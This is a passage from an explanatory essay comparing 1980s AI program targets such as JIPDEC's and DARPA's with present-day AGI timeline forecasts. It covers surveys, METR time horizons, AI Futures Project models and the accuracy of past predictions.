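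Three of the targets took between two and four times as long as planned. JIPDEC allowed 11 years for a 1-dan Go program, and it took 28. Natural conversation took 41 to 43 years instead of 11, and a long drive through the desert took 22 instead of 10. These ratios probably understate the error, because they leave out targets that are still unmet.

"Too early" is a weaker excuse because the committee could have tested its main assumption at the time, without a faster computer, by letting existing programs run longer. If a program that normally answers in one second is given a thousand, its answer shows what a machine a thousand times as fast would produce in one second. An expert system that has run through all its rules gives the same answer however long it runs, but a Monte Carlo Go program plays better the longer it runs, so its developers could see in advance how faster computers would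 improve it. A few weeks of longer runs on the language programs of 1981 would have shown the committee whether faster computers would improve them too.

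## How AGI timeline forecasts are made today

Today's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, come from surveys, prediction websites, mathematical models and the companies building the technology. The predicted dates range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI.

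### Surveys and prediction platforms

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. Others estimated the chance of reaching it within three fixed periods. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, there was a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the team's previous survey, in 2022, that date was 2060.

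The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and got 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Changing the question moved the answer much further than a year of rapid progress did.

The survey is three years old. A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same experts repeatedly. In its first results, from 2025, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

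On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can submit a probability distribution over dates and revise it at any time. The site combines the distributions and scores forecasters once the answer is known. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system to pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, a wide-ranging exam, a set of programming problems, and the assembly of a model car from its instructions. The combined forecast was several decades away in 2020, but during 2025 the median was in the early 2030s.

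### Computing power as a requirement

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model that uses much the same method as DARPA's planners did, comparing the computing power a task needs with the computing power that will be available. But Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a system, which DARPA had left out.

She started from several biological comparisons. The lowest was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computing required, while computing got cheaper and companies spent more on it. Her forecast is the date when some project can afford the training run. Her median for "transformative" AI, with an effect comparable to the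 Industrial Revolution, was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

The comparisons span 17 powers of ten, so the result depends heavily on the weight each one gets. Developers passed the lowest one in 2022, and the systems they trained were not transformative. Few forecasters now rely on this method alone, but some newer models still include a computing requirement, which they estimate from what AI systems can already do.

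### The length of task that AI can finish

Many of those newer estimates rely on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the "50 per cent time horizon" as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the system's speed, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person doing the same tasks.

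METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI system on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

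$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 fits roughly. The formula then gives a 40 per cent chance of success on a 24-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a task of about 1.2 hours.

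The fitted curve can give counterintuitive results. When METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had made the curve shallower. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to just over 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

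The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is because if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every system's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same.

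An error that affects only some task lengths is more serious. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading systems were moving through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was, but this can't explain why growth has stayed fast since.

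*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and AI did worse where the work required judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

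### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. The table applies the recent doubling time and METR's long-run one to this target and two others.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
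| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | September 2031 |

For the one-year task, the slower rate delays the date by about 16 months. Choosing a different task length can shift the date more, and nobody knows which length corresponds to AGI. Requiring 80 per cent reliability would also delay every date. If that requirement shortens the horizon about tenfold, as it does for Opus 4.6, the delay is a year at the fast rate and nearly two at the slow one.

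The starting point is uncertain too. If the true figure in November was 20 hours, each date moves back by one doubling time, which is only 3.6 months at the fast rate. With exponential growth, an error in the starting value changes the forecast date only slightly, but an error in the growth rate can change it a lot when the target is far away.

The rate may also change. METR (2026) accepts there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. If AI could do anything people can do, however long it takes them, there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so on this argument each doubling must eventually take less time than the last.

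Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. With a 5 per cent reduction, they take 72 months and the date is November 2032. METR has little data on how much doublings will speed up, so a forecaster has to choose the reduction largely by judgement, even though this small change moves the date by three years.

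These extrapolations are based on test tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the extrapolations imply.

### Models of AI speeding up AI research

Extrapolating past growth leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. The best-known attempt to include this possibility comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years.

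Its latest forecasts respond to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

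Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities depend on the computing used in training and on methods, which improve by getting more from the same computing. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

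Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, assuming that output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output without extra computing then requires nine times as much work. She gets a range of four to nine after allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

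The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because her starting figure is uncertain and squaring it magnifies any error. If experiments matter more than she assumes, researchers' work would have to speed up even more.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It puts AI's own contribution at 1.7 times, or roughly 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

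| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
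| Simulate the whole process, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's main model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about computing, the difficulty of automating research and the effect of automation on progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large.

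The February date therefore comes from futures that were recently improbable under the model. It moves later if the futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A model that assigned so little probability to the present may have other faults, and Lifland and colleagues examine several possible ones without reaching a firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid some of the model's assumptions, but much of their evidence also comes from Anthropic, so five similar dates provide much weaker support than five separate studies would.

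All the forecasters in the group expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Dates from the laboratories

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might totally fail to meet that goal. Altman gave no probability, so outsiders cannot tell whether the target is also a forecast.

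Anthropic has published a statement that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction more testable and put its probability at around 6 per cent. That estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These companies know unpublished results, but they also have commercial reasons to announce early dates.

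### What has to arrive

| Milestone | Definition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 per cent before 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Not defined by a fixed test | Target of March 2028 |
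| AGI (Metaculus) | Passes four tests, including assembling a model car | Early 2030s (as of 2025) |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 2040 (as of 2022) |
| All tasks (Grace and colleagues) | Every task done better and more cheaply without human help | 2047 (as of 2023) |
| All occupations (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation done better and more cheaply | 2116 (as of 2023) |

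The forecasts with later dates were mostly made earlier, so the table exaggerates how much the definitions matter, but they still matter a good deal. The milestones in the first and third rows concern one kind of work, done mostly on computers, while the survey's milestones include physical work. An AI system could replace every researcher at Anthropic without being able to assemble a model car, and it could do either while costing more than a person.

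Lifland and colleagues put the first two milestones close together because they expect automated researchers to speed up progress towards the second. Someone who agrees with them about 2027 but thinks experiments, factories or robots will slow the next stage could put the second many years later. Quoting either forecast as a date for "AGI" hides this disagreement.

### Forecasts during 2025 and 2026

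The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later, then earlier. In April 2025, two versions of its model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI system better than the best human programmers. Eli Lifland's personal median for AGI was 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November.

In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's report on Anthropic suggested that this help was already large, and revising that expectation was a major reason the forecasts moved earlier in 2026.

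The forecasts had begun to move before that report. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody could say what time horizon an automated coder would need. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, all of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

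Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months had predicted slower progress than occurred.

### How the form differs from the 1980s targets

Most of these forecasts include probabilities, which JIPDEC's targets lacked, so readers can tell a confident forecast from a hopeful one. Today's forecasters also revise their dates in public and usually give reasons, whereas ICOT dropped translation without publishing a revised forecast. Frequent revision helps readers make decisions, but it makes accuracy harder to compare, because anyone who updates every three months will be nearly right just before the event. A fair comparison has to use forecasts made equally far in advance.

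In the 1980s one committee or agency wrote each plan, while today academics, companies, hobbyists and non-profits all publish their own dates. But many of them use the same few measurements, so the large number of forecasters is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their November forecasts, and Cotra's calculation starts from the same report. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, both forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

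The 1980s targets were better in one respect, because many of them had numbers that outsiders could check. "Virtually all tasks" has no such number, so two honest people could disagree for years about whether it has happened. Metaculus avoids this by using a fixed list of tests, but its date may then depend on when an AI system can assemble a model car.

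## Expert optimism in the 1980s and in current forecasts

Money encouraged some of the optimism of the 1980s, but many experts seem to have believed their own forecasts. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion at a 1984 conference in Austin. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who worked on getting computers to understand language, described an old argument with his colleague Eugene Charniak, who had kept warning him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the work was fun and that he thought he could do the things he promised in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He was admitting his own mistake, which suggests that he had meant the forecast.

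### How the planners reasoned

JIPDEC's committee and DARPA both started from expert systems that worked in narrow fields, such as MYCIN for blood infections and R1 for computer orders. These fields suited the method unusually well because specialists could explain what they did and the cases varied little. The early successes therefore came from the easiest problems, but the planners treated them as the beginnings of a general ability and estimated how many more rules it would need.

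A 1982 article in Fortune called this the "first-step fallacy", according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The article explained that the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion. If a program must choose among ten options at every step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and 10 billion possible sequences of ten. A program that searches all of them can look impressive in a demonstration but become useless on a slightly longer problem.

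DARPA scaled up laboratory results in a similar way when it worked out the land vehicle's computing needs from those of a robot in a corridor. The calculation suited corridors, which have steady light and flat floors, but the vehicle in Denver struggled mostly with sun, shadows and dirt, which the robot had not faced.

The Japanese committee based its case on what it called needs and seeds. Society would need better computers in the 1990s, and the seeds already existed in denser chips, larger memories, research on AI and pattern recognition, and the merging of computing with communications. In JIPDEC's words, the committee therefore found it "quite natural to hope" for a "quantum leap" in about ten years. But it listed AI research alongside chips, even though AI lacked the long record of steady improvement that made progress in chips possible to extrapolate.

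In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) separate two kinds of progress that this list mixes up. People can forecast progress fairly well when it depends on "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, but they can hardly forecast new insights at all. One example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Armstrong and Sotala thought a proof was probably not close because the problem was so old, but they had little else to go on. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

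The committee also needed many things to go right together. Its finished computer would understand a description of a problem, write a program to solve it, fit the program to the machine, compose an answer, and take in speech, pictures and ordinary language. It was to do all this "as integrated capacities". Suppose the committee had thought each of these five abilities 80 per cent likely to arrive on time, and that success in one did not affect the others. The chance of getting all five is

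$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or 33 per cent. The chance of getting exactly four is 41 per cent, so the likeliest result is a project in which nearly everything works and the promised computer does not exist. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the finished parts will not fit together, the figure for the whole falls to 26 per cent. To be 80 per cent sure of the whole computer, the committee would have had to be about 96 per cent sure of each ability.

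Planners easily miss this because people who review a project part by part are reassured to hear that each of the five parts will probably succeed. JIPDEC's committee published no probabilities, so nobody can show that it made exactly this mistake. But it had a separate group of themes for each ability, and ICOT built a fast machine and a good operating system but did not produce a computer that could hold a conversation.

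The five abilities were not really independent. If one discovery could have produced them all, the chance of achieving all five might have been as high as 80 per cent. The calculation is a weaker objection to current forecasts because the same kind of neural network now handles text, speech and pictures, so abilities that the committee gave to separate teams have tended to arrive together.

### Dissent in the 1980s

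Few of the doubters at the Tokyo conference in 1981 questioned the project's timetable. C. Read, who ran a research organisation owned by British banks and advised Margaret Thatcher on information technology, had "grave reservations" about the project if the engineering went ahead alone. He worried about unemployment, surveillance and loneliness, and wanted studies of how people should use the machines. Jacques-Louis Lions, president of the French computing research institute INRIA, was certain that at least some parts would succeed, but he complained that the planners had not consulted users enough and asked where they would find the experts.

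Read made one technical point, though he was not an engineer. He said people had to start organising the information for expert systems at once, or the world might have the tools and nothing to use them on. ICOT later had this problem with machine translation.

The Austin panel of 1984 had more technical doubts. Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. He sketched a worst case for 1989 in which Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every AI company had failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter".

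McDermott's scenario is now famous as a prophecy, but he did not think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He was the best-known pessimist of the period, yet even he was too optimistic, since a milder version is roughly what happened. DARPA cancelled its vehicle and cut its spending on AI, while the Fifth Generation project kept its funding.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University came closest to identifying the planners' mistake. He said people saw a few working systems and assumed that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules on a faster machine, which was roughly what DARPA had planned. He thought more rules and more speed would not be enough, because the field had weak theories of what knowledge is and even weaker ones of how to use it.

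He also said expert systems would work on problems that needed a lot of knowledge but little problem-solving. A useful one would be about 10 per cent AI and 90 per cent ordinary software. This description fits R1 and the navy's FRESH system.

Schank also worried that AI systems would need tremendous amounts of knowledge, which people would either have to put in or get the systems to learn for themselves. He thought that even fifty years might not be enough for what he had once planned to do in ten. Thirty-eight years later, machines could converse about most subjects, and they had learned what they knew from text.

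Other panellists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander, from DARPA, expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn away from AI. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, McDermott named several, but for most of them he did not know how much the companies used them or what the systems saved. JIPDEC had built a national plan around expert systems three years earlier.

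Strategic Computing's critics included the vision researchers who objected to Clinton Kelly's timetable. They had the best evidence, because they knew how often their own programs failed. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group, also opposed the programme. It argued that AI systems would break down in situations their designers had not foreseen, and that battles consist largely of such situations. The programme's land vehicle failed in unforeseen situations on a quiet test track.

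Not every sceptical argument was good. A 1984 Fortune article, also quoted by Muehlhauser, reports that Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, dismissed expert systems as largely twenty-year-old techniques that cheap computers had made practical. They concluded that real advances would need new ideas. They were right about expert systems, but someone could have made much the same complaint about neural networks in 2012, and it would have been a poor guide to the next ten years.

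Chandrasekaran had better reasons for doubt than a general pessimist, who is right whenever things go badly. His argument separates the applications that worked from those that didn't. He was not especially gloomy, and told the panel that in many ways AI could not fail. But neither he nor the others gave probabilities, and Schank's fifty years was only a passing remark. Their statements show that a careful person in 1984 could have known the plans were in trouble, but not that anyone could have said when the machines would come.

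### Earlier forecasts of human-level AI

According to Muehlhauser, optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. He thinks people confuse that period with the 1980s when they cite the 1980s, as they often do, as part of a long history of experts expecting human-level AI too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach and then pass human intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

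Some of the most quoted examples of expert optimism are unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers said the reporter had invented scenes and quotations. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also predicted that people would keep their advantage in several kinds of job, including rough manual work and face-to-face work.

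By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to be careful about predicting human-level AI. A later search found only three individual forecasts of it published from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems, though he calls the evidence mixed.

He seems right about the companies that sold expert systems, but less so about Japan. The Japanese targets included natural conversation, translation and answering questions in many professions, which are much broader than anything MYCIN did. JIPDEC also wrote of intelligence approaching a human being's. These targets fall somewhere between a forecast about expert systems and a forecast about AGI.

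The oldest known survey, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, is consistent with Muehlhauser's argument. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, though he may not have run the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Sotala, reports the respondents' answers on when computers would reach adult human intelligence.

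| Answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years, which is not wildly optimistic. The poll seems to have offered nothing between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected thirty-five had to round up or down by fifteen years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet turned out wrong. The fifty-year answers turned out wrong in 2022, which brings the total to 37 of 63. But if AGI arrives by 2030, the twenty people who answered fifty years will have been off by at most eight years.

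Armstrong and Sotala judged predictions much more harshly after studying a collection of 95 published ones. They reduced each prediction to a single date, usually its midpoint or median. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The pattern was similar among non-experts (13 of 33) and among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They found no support for a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

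They also explained why experts might do badly. People acquire good judgement mainly by making many guesses and quickly learning whether they were right, and nobody can practise this way at forecasting an invention that happens once.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects to comparing recent predictions with failed ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures look more optimistic than the full set because short predictions fail first. If the failures in the real data look the same as the full set, the way people make predictions must have changed over time, which weakens the argument that recent predictions repeat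 the old mistakes.

AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them very similar. This supports part of Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion, because forecasts based on evidence ought to change as evidence comes in. But the six public predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

The public predictions and Michie's survey disagree because they cover different people. The failed optimistic predictions came largely from people who chose to speak publicly, and experts who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in 2050. Armstrong and Sotala's method also counts a whole survey as one prediction, so Michie's 63 cautious respondents had no more weight than a single enthusiast.

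### Mathematics: forecasts that were too cautious

Many AI predictions from the past ten years can now be checked against what happened. In mathematics, nearly all the large errors were cases where forecasters underestimated progress.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on two tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The best score on MATH was then about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google system reached 50 per cent in June 2022, less than a year after the forecasts were made. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57 per cent by June 2022, and the best system scored over 67 per cent.

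In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a larger group, of 169 people, for a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to be settled. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

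| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000. But the outcomes were closely related because they all depended on better language models, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. Even so, by their own figures, the chance of all four was at most 2.3 per cent.

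The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected about half that. The real figure was 0.01 million tonnes. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So these forecasters did not consistently overestimate or underestimate technological progress.

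Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. One unresolved question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

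AI researchers' forecasts were even less accurate. Grace and colleagues asked them in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the dates. The researchers expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, but it did so in late 2025. They expected it to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, but by 2026 it had helped to prove much harder ones, including the Riemann hypothesis.

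The experts were more accurate about StarCraft, a strategy game. They expected AI to beat the best players in 2020, and a DeepMind program reached the game's top league in 2019. But they expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and no robot could. They placed laundry folding thirty years before success on the Putnam, a mathematics competition, but AI succeeded on the Putnam first.

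### Software, revenue and *AI 2027*

More recent forecasts over shorter periods have been closer. At the end of 2024, an AI Digest survey asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025. They expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in which AI fixes real faults in published software, and the actual top score was 81 per cent. Their revenue forecast for the leading AI companies was about half the actual figure. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey was partly meant to track whether the world was heading towards AI that automates its own research. Cotra also took part, and reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

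*AI 2027* is a harder case because its story runs for several years and each stage depends on the one before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario. It found that progress on numerical measures was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had described. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three.

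AI 2027 forecast a SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than the scenario's leading company, though its revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the forecast. AI helped AI companies' own researchers much less than forecast, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

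The overall figure depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent, but the authors averaged by category to stop computing from dominating the result. The figure for METR's time horizon is 104 per cent when compared with the authors' model, or 66 per cent when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

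By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. They had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slower than predicted, so not all of the rise came from faster progress. They listed some clear misses outside the technology: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, American companies' security was worse than in the scenario, and a survey did not show the expected rise in public concern about AI. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

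*AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, using measures they chose, but the numbers are public and most of the grades were unfavourable. On the same scale, progress towards the 1980s targets for Go, conversation and desert driving ran at 26 to 45 per cent of the planned pace. *AI 2027* has done much better so far, though its grades cover less than a year and a half and its boldest predictions are for 2027.

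Other scorecards are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts for the years since 2018. The totals don't show whether the forecasts were long shots, for which a 48 per cent hit rate would be excellent, or near certainties, for which it would be poor. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, four undecided and one wrong, which was that freely available models would fade away.

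### Driverless cars and radiology

Forecasters have been much too optimistic about some closely watched uses of AI. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford planned a driverless taxi service for 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020.

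Google's car project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. If service in a few suburbs counts as meeting Brin's forecast, it came about three years late. Ford closed its joint venture in 2022 without launching the service, and Tesla began carrying paying passengers only in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car.

Robotaxis now operate as an ordinary business in some American cities, but not on every road. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). That month California barred its cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country.

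The closure shows why the last part took so long. A program can set a record on MATH by solving half the problems, but a car can't go on the road if it fails at half of all roadworks. Developers could show a car driving well on most days by 2012, then spent over a decade on the unusual days, a problem similar to the one DARPA's engineers in Denver had faced.

A forecast about radiology went wrong in a different way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI did become very good at reading many specific kinds of scan, and hospitals bought a lot of it. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the result, and cheaper scan-reading may have increased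 the number of scans. The Mayo Clinic employed about 50% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Direction and size of the errors

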